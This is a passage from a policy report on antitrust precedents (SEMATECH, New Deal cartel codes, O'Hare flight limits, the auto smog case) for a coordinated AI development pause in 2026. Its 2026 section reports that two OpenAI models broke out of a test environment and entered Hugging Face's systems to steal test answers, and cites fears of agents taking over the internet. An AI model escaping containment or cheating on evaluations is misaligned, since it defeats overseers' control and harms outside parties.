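Chip-making itself was harder to share. SEMATECH needed real chips to practise on, so AT&T and IBM each supplied the technology for one of their memory chips. But AT&T considered its technology proprietary, and SEMATECH could not give the other members the detailed process data. SEMATECH's chief operating officer told GAO that members would therefore gain nothing if his engineers further raised the yield of AT&T's chip (the percentage of chips that were usable). For the next stage, SEMATECH paid Hewlett-Packard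 to design test devices and planned to give every member the process data for them.

SEMATECH's early rules on sharing its results strongly favored members. For two years it licensed results only to members, and after that other American firms could license them for a nominal royalty. A company that developed a machine with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to non-members for a year. Equipment makers and non-members objected fiercely to this "holdback", and SEMATECH dropped it in 1991. SEMATECH also abandoned the two-year licensing rule. Members kept the right to receive new machines first, which could put them six to nine months ahead.

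### From making chips to improving tools

SEMATECH had planned to spend more than 80 percent of its budget internally, largely on building and running its factory. It changed that plan in 1989, after an internal study found that members intended to buy less than 40 percent of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers. At that level, the American equipment industry might not survive. By 1991 about 48 percent of the budget went to outside research, mainly through contracts with suppliers, according to GAO's *Federal Research* (1992).

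Members' secrecy was probably a contributing cause of the change and not the main one, since GAO attributed the change to the suppliers' decline. Companies could learn only a limited amount from a shared production line if each kept its most valuable process knowledge to itself. The chief operating officer also said that making wafers, the silicon discs that hold the chips, from start to finish duplicated what members already did. Grindley, Mowery and Silverman (1994), in *SEMATECH and collaborative research*, judged that the original aim of developing next-generation manufacturing technology had proved hard to achieve.

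Members could work together more easily on tools, because they all bought them and wanted them to be reliable. Most suppliers were small companies that could not afford a clean room, the dust-free space where chips are made. SEMATECH let them install and test their machines in its own. It also developed common methods for evaluating equipment, so suppliers had less need to adapt products for each customer. Under guidelines from 1990, members were to tell their main suppliers about their plans and how well the suppliers' machines performed. Executives at 23 of the 26 suppliers that GAO interviewed said relations with members had improved since then.

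Members also learned from one another. They often discovered that they had been "protecting similar trade secrets" and struggling with similar problems, so some of their secrecy had gained them little.

GAO thought SEMATECH should have studied the suppliers before it built anything. A cheaper facility for testing individual machines might have served it better than a full production line, and by 1992 SEMATECH was using only about 60 percent of the factory's capacity.

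### Did members spend less on research?

Irwin and Klenow, two economists at the University of Chicago, considered two reasons why a company might join SEMATECH. The first is commitment. Some research benefits competitors so much that no company wants to pay for it alone, and a consortium can commit them all to paying. If companies joined for this reason, SEMATECH should have raised members' total research spending by up to the 1 percent of sales they paid in dues. The second is sharing. If companies had been doing the same research separately, they could do it once together and spend less.

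Simple arithmetic shows how large the saving could be. If 14 members of equal size each pay 1 percent of their sales and the government doubles the total, each member has access to research worth 28 percent of its own sales. If a member can drop *θ* dollars of its own research for each dollar the consortium spends, it cuts that research by 28*θ* percent of sales. After the 1 percent it pays in dues, its total spending falls by 28*θ* − 1 percent of sales.

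Irwin and Klenow used the accounts of 71 companies from 1970 to 1993 to compare research spending, as a share of sales, between six SEMATECH members and the non-members. They allowed for each company's age and usual level of spending, and for changes that affected the whole industry in a given year. They concluded that SEMATECH had lowered members' research spending by about 1.4 percent of sales. The members in the sample sold $20.7 billion of products in 1991, so the saving came to roughly $300 million a year.

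In the formula, a saving of 1.4 percent implies that *θ* was only about 0.09. Each dollar the consortium spent replaced about nine cents of a member's own research spending, but the member had contributed so little of that dollar that it still saved money.

In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang later reran the analysis and found serious mistakes. Twelve of the 71 companies were not directly involved in making semiconductors. The published table had swapped two sets of results, and an estimated fall of 1.04 percentage points should have been about 0.01. Another estimate, which gave larger companies more weight, was still a fall of 1.53 points.

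Flamm and Wang then added 46 companies and five more years of data. Their results varied with the method and the choice of companies, and the margins of error were wide. They concluded, with reservations, that SEMATECH had reduced its members' research spending somewhat. That there was a reduction is therefore more believable than the $300 million figure.

They also disagreed about whether a saving would mean the subsidy was unnecessary. Irwin and Klenow argued that companies do not need a subsidy to join a project that saves them money. Flamm and Wang replied that sharing can also lead to research that nobody would otherwise do. For example, two companies might each need to finish the same preliminary research before starting separate projects of their own. Splitting the cost of the preliminary research could make both of those projects worth doing. On this view, lower spending doesn't show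 whether the subsidy was justified.

### What members gained

*Estimating the Benefits from Collaboration* (Link, Teece and Finan, 1996) calculates the rate of return to member companies from a sample of projects that SEMATECH had finished by April 1993. This measure is useful to a company deciding whether to renew its membership, but less useful to a government, because it leaves out what non-members and the public gained or lost.

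Flamm and Wang also describe a dissertation by John Horrigan on how share prices reacted to SEMATECH's technical announcements. Prices rose for members that made both chips and the systems that used them, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, but changed little for members that mainly made chips, such as Intel.

Intel was more enthusiastic, believing that better yields and more efficient production had saved it $200 million to $300 million in return for about $17 million a year. SEMATECH later claimed, according to Silicon Semiconductor, that its members earned an annual return of 540 percent. Companies and consortia have reasons to defend money they have already spent, so these figures deserve less weight than the independent studies.

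### Why chips recovered

SEMATECH's original goal was to restore American leadership in chip manufacturing by 1993. In September 1992, GAO expected it to show by the end of the year that it could make state-of-the-art chips with only American equipment. That would only bring the United States level with Japan in equipment, and Japanese companies would still make chips more cheaply because their yields were higher. GAO thought the original goal had been unrealistic for a five-year programme with $200 million a year.

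By then American chip makers and equipment suppliers seemed to have stopped losing world market share. Another of GAO's *Federal Research* reports that year called it "unclear" how much of the credit belonged to SEMATECH. Several other changes had helped:

- The dollar had fallen sharply, which made American chips cheaper abroad.
- A 1986 trade agreement with Japan had reduced foreign competition.
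- Microprocessors, in which American companies were strong, had become more important relative to memory chips.

Irwin and Klenow thought these three changes might explain most of the recovery. Korean companies such as Samsung were also expanding, which put pressure on Japan's memory-chip makers.

The timing supports this caution, because American chip makers' profits began to recover in 1988 and SEMATECH did not complete the first chips made entirely in its own factory until March 1989. It could still have contributed to the industry's success in the 1990s, as many people in the American industry believe, because by then its work with suppliers had had time to produce better machines.

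### Small firms and departing members

The minimum and maximum dues favored large companies.

| Annual chip sales | Dues | Share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $1 million | 5 percent |
| $500 million | $5 million | 1 percent |
| $5 billion | $15 million | 0.3 percent |

Executives at smaller companies, such as Cypress Semiconductor, said they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year or more. Even if these companies had joined, they might have had little influence over the research. GAO interviewed executives at ten chip makers outside the consortium, and most said they stayed out mainly because of the cost. Their companies had generally benefited slightly or not at all, although five of the ten executives thought SEMATECH was making the American industry at least moderately more competitive.

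Defenders replied that outsiders could buy the improved machines too. William Spencer, who ran SEMATECH after Noyce, made this argument in an article with Peter Grindley. The argument became much stronger once the one-year holdback ended. Horrigan's share-price study also found some evidence that non-members benefited. But the president of VLSI Research, a firm that followed the industry, said that if outsiders received everything members did, nobody would have a reason to pay dues.

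GAO suggested a compromise in which small companies could become associates and take part in some of the programme. Several outsiders had said that access to seminars, workshops and technical papers would help them most, so the compromise would have addressed much of their complaint with little burden on the members.

LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they were leaving SEMATECH, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that it had drifted from developing better manufacturing processes to giving money to equipment companies. But tools were the easiest thing for the group to share, and most members told GAO that the guidelines on working with suppliers were among SEMATECH's most important initiatives.

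It is harder to say whether SEMATECH weakened competition among its members. It connected most of the large American chip makers, and Duso and colleagues associate such wide connections with collusion. But neither Irwin and Klenow nor Link and his co-authors tested whether members raised their prices, and the share-price study could not settle the question. In the opinion of one speaker at a National Academies symposium, members had competed as intensely as before.

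Serious harm to competition is less likely because members still did most of their research separately, and SEMATECH did not limit how much of it they did. They also faced powerful Japanese competitors, who could have taken customers from an American cartel.

### After the subsidy

In 1992 the Pentagon proposed phasing out SEMATECH's special funding and paying for semiconductor research project by project. SEMATECH announced in mid-1994 that it would give up its federal subsidy, which ended in fiscal year 1996. Its members then contributed more than they had before. Flamm and Wang considered this the one certain sign that many members valued SEMATECH, because they kept buying its research without public help.

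The consortium also stopped being purely American. In 1995 it decided to work with foreign companies on technology for larger, 12-inch wafers. It set up International SEMATECH for such projects in 1998 and merged into it the following year. By the early 2000s it had 13 members, five of them foreign.

This was a surprising outcome for a project that began as a defence against foreign competition, but it had become hard to keep American and foreign companies separate. Japan bought 42 percent of the world's chip-making equipment in 1991, so American suppliers needed Japanese customers. Several members were already developing chips with foreign partners, including IBM with Toshiba and Siemens, and Texas Instruments with Hitachi. GAO had warned in 1992 that these ties made it difficult to tell how much of SEMATECH's benefit stayed in the United States.

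Other governments and industries studied the SEMATECH model, and it greatly influenced Japan's chip consortia in the mid-1990s. Interest in Washington revived after Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises American chip making. *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws lessons from SEMATECH for the National Semiconductor Technology Center, a research centre planned under that law.

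### One step away from the product

Mayer attributed SEMATECH's early progress partly to its choice of goals, which were "far enough removed from the product end" of research for rivals to cooperate, yet close enough to be commercially useful within a few years. Tools and methods for testing them met both conditions. Every member lost money when a machine broke down, and a better way to evaluate machines did not win any of them customers. AT&T did not share its process data, which was too close to the products it sold.

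Mayer warned against assuming that other industries could do the same. SEMATECH had large, resourceful members, wide agreement that its industry mattered to the country, and a supervising agency that understood the technology and wanted the project to succeed commercially. Frontier labs have some of these advantages. Their pooled safety work could also avoid directly involving their products if the labs shared tests but not training methods.

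SEMATECH offers no such support for a coordinated pause, because its purpose was to make the industry move faster. The goal of its 1989 plan was to put members six to twelve months ahead of their leading foreign rivals, and the goal of a new plan in 1992 was to shorten the time between generations of technology. Members may have spent less on research by avoiding duplicate work, but each remained free to develop new chips as fast as it could.

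## Has Washington ever let competitors jointly cut output or slow down?

Washington has let competitors jointly cut output in peacetime as well as in wartime. Between 1933 and 1935 Congress let industries agree to produce less. In 2004 federal officials got airlines to cut flights at Chicago's O'Hare airport, although the airlines never negotiated with one another. But Washington took two other groups of companies to court. Oil companies accused of raising gasoline prices in 1935 said officials had encouraged them, and in 1969 the Justice Department alleged that car makers had used a joint research programme to delay pollution controls.

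### Cotton mills under the New Deal

When Franklin Roosevelt became president in March 1933, about a quarter of American workers were unemployed and prices had been falling for more than three years. Many businessmen blamed excessive competition. The National Industrial Recovery Act (NIRA), which Roosevelt signed that June, let an industry write its own "code of fair competition". Once the president approved a code, it bound every firm in the industry, including those that opposed it. Anything a firm did to comply was exempt from the antitrust laws, which is stronger protection than the defence the DPA now offers. In return, firms had to accept minimum wages, maximum working hours and their workers' right to organise. More than 500 industries adopted codes.

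The cotton textile industry had the first one. Time reported that in the spring of 1933 the directors of its trade association, the Cotton-Textile Institute, proposed a 40-hour week for workers and an 80-hour week for mills. But the institute's head, George Sloan, could win over the owners of only 10 million of the industry's 30 million spindles, the rods that twist fibre into yarn. He planned to ask for Roosevelt's help once he had 20 million. A mill that cut its hours risked losing orders to mills that kept running, so an agreement among a third of the industry was unlikely to last.

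The code removed that risk by limiting every mill to two 40-hour shifts a week, which left machines idle for at least 88 of the week's 168 hours. Roosevelt first approved the code on July 9, on condition that his approval would lapse after four months unless he renewed it. In *Executive Order 6206-A*, Roosevelt (1933) recorded that the industry had asked him to withdraw this condition, and he gave the code his final approval on July 16.

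An industry committee then ran the code, supervised by a new agency, the National Recovery Administration. In a typical decision, recorded in the agency's *Code of Fair Competition for the Cotton Textile Industry* (1934), the committee recommended a two-shift limit on the machines that some mills used to finish wide sheeting. The government approved the limit, and running the machines longer became an unfair trade practice. Other orders temporarily cut machine hours for particular products, such as fine goods and wide bed sheeting, according to the agency's *Codes of Fair Competition*. Some industries' codes also restricted new plants and machinery.

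### Did the codes reduce output?

The New Deal's government-sponsored cartels reduced manufacturing output, according to economist Jason Taylor's *The Output Effects of Government Sponsored Cartels During the New Deal* (2002). This contradicts some theorists' argument that a cartel can make an industry efficient enough to produce more. Taylor's *Cartel Code Attributes and Cartel Performance* (2007) followed 66 industries month by month and found that output grew significantly more slowly while their cartel codes were in force. Industries with more complex codes restricted competition more successfully than those with simple ones.

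Before-and-after comparisons can exaggerate the codes' effect, because many manufacturers rushed to produce goods in the summer of 1933 before the codes raised their labor costs. Differences between industries are therefore useful evidence. Schuldt and Taylor (2018), in *Cartel Attributes and Cartel Performance*, found that industries that already had a trade association were better at cutting output or raising prices. We would expect this if the codes were responsible, since an association could help write workable rules and watch for cheating.

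Cheating became a serious problem in 1934. Firms that followed their code could display a Blue Eagle emblem, and shoppers were supposed to avoid businesses that had lost it. Many firms seem to have complied at first because they overestimated the risk of punishment, then stopped once they saw how small it was. A coordinated pause in AI development could fail the same way. Even with a full antitrust exemption, labs would need rules precise enough to check and a penalty their rivals took seriously.

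Economists disagree more about what the codes did to the economy as a whole. In *New Deal Policies and the Persistence of the Great Depression*, Cole and Ohanian (2004) tried to explain why the recovery was weak while real wages in several industries rose well above their trend. In their model, policies that limited competition and strengthened workers' bargaining power account for about 60 percent of the gap between actual output and its trend.

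Eggertsson (2012), in *Was the New Deal Contractionary?*, reached the opposite conclusion, using a model in which prices adjust slowly and interest rates cannot fall below zero. If prices are falling by 5 percent a year, even an interest-free loan is expensive, because the borrower repays it in dollars that buy more. Cartels that stop prices from falling make borrowing cheaper in real terms, which encourages spending. Eggertsson claimed this only for emergencies with zero interest rates and deflation. Ji (2021), in *The Effect of New Deal Policies Revisited*, pointed out that the result also depends on how strongly demand and supply respond to prices, and that under other assumptions the same policies shrink the economy.

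This dispute has little bearing on AI labs, which would not be pausing to end a depression. Taylor's industry data are more relevant because they indicate that rivals can slow themselves down when the government permits it.

### A poultry case ends the codes

The Supreme Court ended the codes on May 27, 1935, in *A.L.A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States*. The Schechter brothers, who ran slaughterhouses in Brooklyn, had appealed their convictions for breaking New York's live poultry code. The justices ruled unanimously for the brothers, holding that Congress had given the president almost unlimited power to make law by approving codes, and that the brothers' local sales lay outside Congress's power over interstate commerce.

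The act had only a few weeks left to run, but the ruling made it much harder for Congress to renew the scheme. Neumann, Taylor and Taylor describe labor and product markets as relatively free of intervention for the next 22 months in *The Behavior of the Labor Market*.

The limits on Congress's commerce power would be a small obstacle to an AI law today, because courts now interpret that power much more broadly and frontier labs sell their models nationwide. The objection about delegated power is more serious. If Congress let labs write a binding pause and the president approve it, opponents would cite *Schechter*. Congress could reduce that risk by specifying what kind of development the labs could pause, on what evidence and for how long.

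### Oil companies and their "dancing partners"

The oil industry had a code too. Prospectors found an enormous oil field in East Texas in 1930, and crude oil at one point sold for as little as 10 or 15 cents a barrel. Small refiners had almost nowhere to store gasoline, so they sold what their regular customers didn't buy for whatever price they could get. The Interior Secretary, who administered the code, told an industry committee in 1933, "Our task is to stabilize the oil industry upon a profitable basis." He later approved four programmes under which large companies bought the surplus gasoline, but the programmes did not work.

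In early 1935 the large companies organised another programme without going through the formal approval process. Justice Douglas (1940) described it in the Supreme Court's opinion in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* Each month a committee estimated how much surplus gasoline the small refiners in the central oil fields would have. Each large company took at least one small refiner as its "dancing partner" and bought its surplus at the market price. Nobody signed a contract, and no company faced a penalty for refusing.

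The companies bought 757 railway tank cars of gasoline in the first month. The lowest quoted price of the cheapest grade rose from 3.5 cents a gallon on March 6 to 4.75 cents in early June. A new federal law against shipping illegally produced oil probably contributed to the rise, but the justices thought it was enough that the buying programme had contributed too. They did not need proof that anyone had produced less. Prosecutors had no substantial evidence that the large companies had persuaded small refiners to cut production, but the companies could raise prices just by keeping the surplus off the open market.

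The companies had some reason to think officials approved. Charles Arnott, the Socony-Vacuum executive who led the effort, sat on the oil code's official planning committee. Until June 1935, that committee paid the expenses of the group that matched buyers with sellers. At trial, the companies offered evidence that federal oil officials had encouraged the programme, cooperated with it or at least gone along with it. The judge excluded the evidence, and the jury convicted the companies.

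The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions. The NIRA exempted price fixing only under a code provision that the president had approved. Government employees' knowledge or tacit approval of the programme was not enough. The justices added that even an approved programme would have become illegal if the companies had continued it after the act expired. The buying had continued into 1936, months after *Schechter*.

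If a White House adviser told AI labs that a coordinated pause sounded sensible, the labs would be in much the same position as the oil companies. For legal protection, they would have to use a procedure that Congress had created, such as section 708 of the DPA, and end the pause when that protection ended. Informal encouragement would not protect pooled safety work either, but the labs would need protection less for that work.

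### Fewer flights at O'Hare

In 2004, airlines at O'Hare cut their flights under a procedure that Congress had created the year before. Earlier federal limits on flights there had lapsed in 2002, and airlines then added so many that delays spread across the country. In January 2004 the two largest, American and United, each agreed with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to trim their peak schedules, and they cut further that spring. FlightGlobal reported that the two cuts came to 7.5 percent, and that the airlines blamed low-cost competitors for adding flights in the meantime. By the end of June the airport had recorded 58,578 delays, more than in any full year from 2000 through 2002.

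The FAA then called a meeting under 49 U.S.C. § 41722 (reproduced in FindLaw's *Delay reduction actions*, 2024). The head of the FAA must chair the meeting and open it to every airline with scheduled flights. Participants may discuss only the airports and hours the FAA has identified. The FAA must tell the airlines its targets at least 48 hours before the meeting and publish a transcript within three business days after it. An airline offering to cut flights must make that offer to the head of the FAA "rather than to another carrier".

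The law contains no antitrust exemption. The FAA's *Operating Limitations at Chicago O'Hare International Airport* (2004), the notice that announced the meeting, warned that the antitrust laws applied to the meeting and to all preparations for it. The FAA therefore worked out a procedure with the Justice Department:

1. The FAA would publish the total number of flights it wanted to remove, without a target for any particular airline.
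2. At the opening session, it would forbid airlines to discuss flight cuts, fares, markets or marketing plans in front of one another.
3. Each airline would meet FAA staff alone and offer to cancel or move a specific number of flights. A transcriber would record this session too.
4. The FAA would add up the offers, show the airlines the new totals without naming anyone, and hold more private sessions if it needed further cuts.
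5. It would turn the final offers into a binding order.

An airline could not make its offer conditional on what a particular rival did, but could make it conditional on the FAA achieving a certain overall reduction. This eased the problem Sloan had faced with the cotton mills. American could offer to give up flights without fearing that it would be the only one to do so, and without having to ask United for a promise.

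American and United had 86 percent of O'Hare's flights between them, so despite the secrecy, each could roughly work out the other's cuts by subtracting its own from the total. Under a similar procedure for AI, frontier labs could make the same kind of estimate because there are only a few of them.

The Justice Department wrote that it did not currently intend to bring an antitrust case against airlines that followed this procedure. Its letter could not stop anyone else from suing, but a plaintiff would have had to prove an agreement among the airlines, and the procedure gave the airlines little chance to make one.

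United agreed to cut 20 arrivals between noon and 8 p.m., and American agreed to cut 17. Four airlines with few flights at O'Hare could each add up to eight arrivals a day, according to PBS (2004). The FAA's order of August 18 limited scheduled arrivals to 88 an hour for most of the day, starting in November. It covered U.S. and Canadian airlines but not other foreign ones, which had about 2.6 percent of peak arrivals.

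The FAA's *Operating Limitations at Chicago O'Hare International Airport* (2005) reports that total minutes of arrival delay fell by about 22 percent over the first four months of the limits. The weather was good at first and worse later, which makes the limits' exact effect hard to isolate. But an independent model had predicted a 20 percent fall, so luck is unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

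The city of Chicago thought O'Hare could handle 92 arrivals an hour. Business Travel News' *Feds, Airlines Reach O'Hare Pact* reported criticism that the limits could stifle competition and did nothing to solve the long-term problem. In 2005, the FAA responded to similar concerns by saying that airlines still seemed able to offer competitive schedules, but it did not report what had happened to fares. That omission matters because higher prices are the usual harm from restricting output.

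The airlines could not agree on what to do with landing rights that their holders had given up or left unused. Two airlines wanted to give priority to those that had made cuts, and two wanted to give it to those with a small presence at O'Hare. The FAA decided not to reassign the unused rights.

### When the airlines refused

The FAA used the same law at O'Hare again in March 2026, but the airlines cooperated less. American and United had both announced expansion plans, and United said publicly that it did not want American to grow at its expense. Published summer schedules exceeded 3,080 flights on peak days, counting arrivals and departures, while construction was slowing the airport down. The Federal Register's *Operating Limitations at Chicago O'Hare International Airport* (2026) describes two rounds of meetings, monitored by Justice Department antitrust staff. The first round ended without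 an agreement. In April the FAA imposed a limit of 2,708 flights a day from May 17 to October 24.

The FAA could do this because it has separate authority over the use of American airspace. In 2004 the airlines knew that it might impose cuts if they offered too few, so their offers were not entirely voluntary.

The 2026 dispute was mainly about how to share the cuts. The FAA allocated flights in proportion to each airline's approved schedule for the previous summer. United objected that this ignored a more recent reallocation of the airport's gates, and suggested several other baselines, including the schedules the FAA had approved for 2026. The FAA answered that basing the cuts on planned flights would give airlines a reason to submit unrealistic schedules before the next meeting. AI labs that expected a pause might likewise hurry to start large training runs, or announce bigger ones than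 they intended, to secure a larger allowance.

### The smog case

The O'Hare flight cuts improved the service that remained. By contrast, the Justice Department believed that a group of car makers had slowed work on a problem they claimed to be solving together.

By the early 1950s scientists had linked the smog over Los Angeles to car exhaust. General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and other manufacturers agreed in 1953 to research pollution controls jointly through their trade association, and shared the resulting patents without charging royalties. In January 1969, after deciding against criminal charges, the Justice Department brought a civil suit against the association, those three companies and American Motors.

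It alleged that they had conspired for more than 15 years to avoid competing on pollution controls. According to the complaint, they had agreed that none of them would install a new device before the others. In 1961, for example, they allegedly agreed that cars sold outside California would not get a device that recycled engine fumes until the 1963 models, although they could have fitted it a year earlier. They also allegedly tried to delay exhaust controls in California until the 1967 models.

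The car makers denied all of this and said they had worked together to speed up the technology. The Pop History Dig notes that few advances in pollution control reached new cars between 1953 and 1969. That is consistent with a conspiracy, but even companies that were competing hard might have done little until a government required it, because a driver who pays extra for a cleaner exhaust gets almost none of the benefit.

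No court decided which explanation was right, because the parties settled. On October 29, 1969, a federal judge in Los Angeles approved a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. The companies paid no fine and admitted nothing. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), a later version of the decree, states that the parties agreed to it without a trial or a finding on any issue of fact.

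The decree barred the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators on safety and emission standards, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). The second ban was unusually strict, because antitrust law normally lets rivals lobby the government together.

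New York City appealed the settlement, but the U.S. Supreme Court (1970) affirmed it. The settlement ended the federal case, but fifteen states then asked the U.S. Supreme Court (1970) to hear their own suit against the same companies. Other plaintiffs sought court orders in private litigation, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*. The car makers argued that a judge could only prevent future violations, and that the decree had already done so.

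This case is relevant to AI labs' pooled safety work as well as to a coordinated pause. The companies were accused of agreeing not to get ahead of one another on safety. Labs could jointly develop a better way to detect dangerous behaviour in a model, but if they also promised that none would adopt it before the rest, they would risk the same accusation. The NCRPA would not protect that promise, because it excludes most agreements on how members market or provide their own products.

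### Who decided, and who could stop it

The four cases differ most in how much the companies decided for themselves.

| Case | Who decided | Who was bound | Who watched | When it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton code | The industry proposed limits and the government approved them | Every cotton mill | An industry committee, under a federal agency | May 1935, when the Supreme Court struck down the codes |
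| Gasoline buying | The large oil companies | Nobody formally, though participants felt obliged to buy | The companies' own committees | 1936, after more than a year |
| O'Hare, 2004 | Each airline made offers and the FAA issued the order | American and Canadian airlines with scheduled flights | The FAA, with the Justice Department invited to the meeting | October 2008, after several extensions |
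| Pollution controls | The car makers, according to the Justice Department | The car makers, allegedly | Their trade association | The 1969 decree banned the alleged conduct |

O'Hare attracted less legal trouble than the others, and government approval alone does not explain why, because the president had approved the cotton code too. The airlines gave up much more control than the cotton mills did. A mill's competitors sat on the committee that proposed its machine hours, while United's competitors had no part in deciding how many flights it could keep. That makes O'Hare the better precedent for a coordinated pause. However, the FAA had decades of data on how many planes an airport could handle, and an official deciding how far to slow AI development would have much less evidence to work from.

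The O'Hare limits also lasted far longer than planned. The FAA had expected an order of no more than six months, but it extended the order several times and then replaced it with a rule that kept the limit of 88 arrivals until October 31, 2008. AviationPros' *FAA Extends Caps on O'Hare's Arrivals* explains that the FAA chose this date to match the opening of the first part of a runway expansion, which would let the airport handle more than 50,000 extra arrivals a year without longer delays. A coordinated pause could have a similar end point if the labs were waiting for something specific, such as a security upgrade or a reliable test for one dangerous ability, but setting one would be much harder if the pause were meant to last until AI was "safe".

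## What did AI companies ask Washington for in 2026, and how did it answer?

In 2026 AI companies first said they might slow down together, then asked for antitrust protection to discuss it. President Trump resisted a coordinated slowdown. Members of Congress drafted an antitrust exemption broad enough to cover one, but as of early December it does not appear to have become law.

### A conditional promise and a petition

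Anthropic reported in June that its Claude models were writing most of the code merged into its codebase. It was concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over more and more of the work of designing their successors. The Anthropic Institute, part of the company, said it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner" (quoted in Lawfare). Anthropic could not meet that condition alone, because it needed its rivals to slow down and a way to check that they had.

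A security breach in July made the idea more urgent. Two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI paused on its own, not by agreement with other firms, so section 1 of the Sherman Act did not apply.

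On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signers included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

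They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause now but wanted to be able to have one later, with a third party's support.

Building such tools is mostly pooled safety work. For instance, labs could jointly develop a way for an outside body to measure how much computing power each lab uses, without the labs seeing one another's figures. The serious antitrust problem would begin if the labs agreed on how much computing power to use.

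### What the waiver was for

Amodei went further in mid-September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to improve their models more slowly. He worried that AI was already speeding up AI research, and feared that within six to 12 months a group of agents like those in the Hugging Face breach could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

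He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and the antitrust request concerned the second. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination that would help with pacing were "legally challenging" and would need government support. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), he said that government mediation would help and that labs would need a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations.

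A waiver for conversations is a modest request, and its value depends on what the labs discuss. They can already discuss many safety standards and tests under the rule of reason. A waiver would matter most for talks about how fast each lab will develop its models, which carry much more antitrust risk. But a waiver limited to talks might protect the labs while they negotiated a coordinated pause, but not once they carried it out.

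Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting model training. Although that difference is important for a lab's business, it matters little under antitrust law, because an agreement to slow down is still an output restriction.

Under *Socony-Vacuum*, informal White House approval would not protect the labs from antitrust liability. They would need to get a new exemption from Congress or use an existing procedure such as section 708 of the DPA.

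### Altman would not wait

Two days after the essay appeared, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. According to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, an Associated Press report by Huamani and Chan (2026), Altman also welcomed the idea of federal safety standards and said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in letting in outside evaluators.

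Altman and Amodei may have had different kinds of slowdown in mind. Altman said that progress should be slower than it could be because "interventions like safety cases and monitoring have significant costs". (A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.) A lab that decides on its own to take longer and test more thoroughly needs no waiver. Amodei's limits on the rate of progress would require rivals to agree, or a government to impose them.

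OpenAI's approach shows that antitrust law had not stopped the labs from working together. It also carried a legal risk. Within days, four consumers cited both men's public statements in a lawsuit alleging an unlawful agreement to slow down.

### The White House

President Trump resisted a coordinated slowdown. Huamani and Chan listed his resistance among the main obstacles, along with competition at home and abroad and the companies' pursuit of profit. His administration had long favored light regulation, hoping to keep American AI ahead of China's.

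David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, had made a similar argument in August against creating an AI regulator. He called it "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences. Fortune (2026) reported his view that models would wait in long queues for approval, which would "handicap the U.S. relative to China". Sacks was discussing regulation, not antitrust, but his point about China applies equally to a coordinated pause among American labs.

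Amodei accepted that China was a difficulty but argued that an international speed limit on self-improving AI would give up "relatively little strategic advantage" if it slowed progress from extremely fast to somewhat fast. That depends on China agreeing to the limit and other countries being able to verify compliance. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Huamani and Chan that the necessary cooperation between companies and governments was "highly unrealistic".

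The administration had fewer objections to delaying models itself, and Nolan reports that it restricted several in the two months before the July petition. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found it had abilities similar to those that prompted the restrictions on Anthropic. These delays did not require an antitrust waiver because neither company had to make an agreement with a rival.

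The White House later accepted some parts of Amodei's plan that did not involve labs agreeing on pace. Its Accord on Super Intelligence advocated industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), and the White House moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

### The exemption that Congress drafted

Some members of Congress had been working on an exemption for months before Amodei asked for a waiver. On June 18 Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, offered one as an amendment to a House bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). On July 23 Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced a revised version as a separate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026).

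The sponsors presented the bill mainly as a defence against "distillation", in which a foreign lab sends an American model millions of queries and uses the answers to train a cheaper rival. Senator Schiff's office said in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) that the bill would also let companies coordinate to delay or limit the deployment of high-risk models. The text is much broader, covering agreements to delay or limit the "release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI, so labs could use it to coordinate a pause in training as well as a delayed launch.

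The bill protects companies that exchange in good faith information or assistance related to a listed risk, including software, hardware, data and staff. The listed risks include theft by a country such as China, help with building weapons, disruption of critical infrastructure, loss of human control over an AI system, and AI that improves itself in a way that makes those dangers substantially more likely. Companies that receive information must have reasonable internal controls to limit its use for other purposes.

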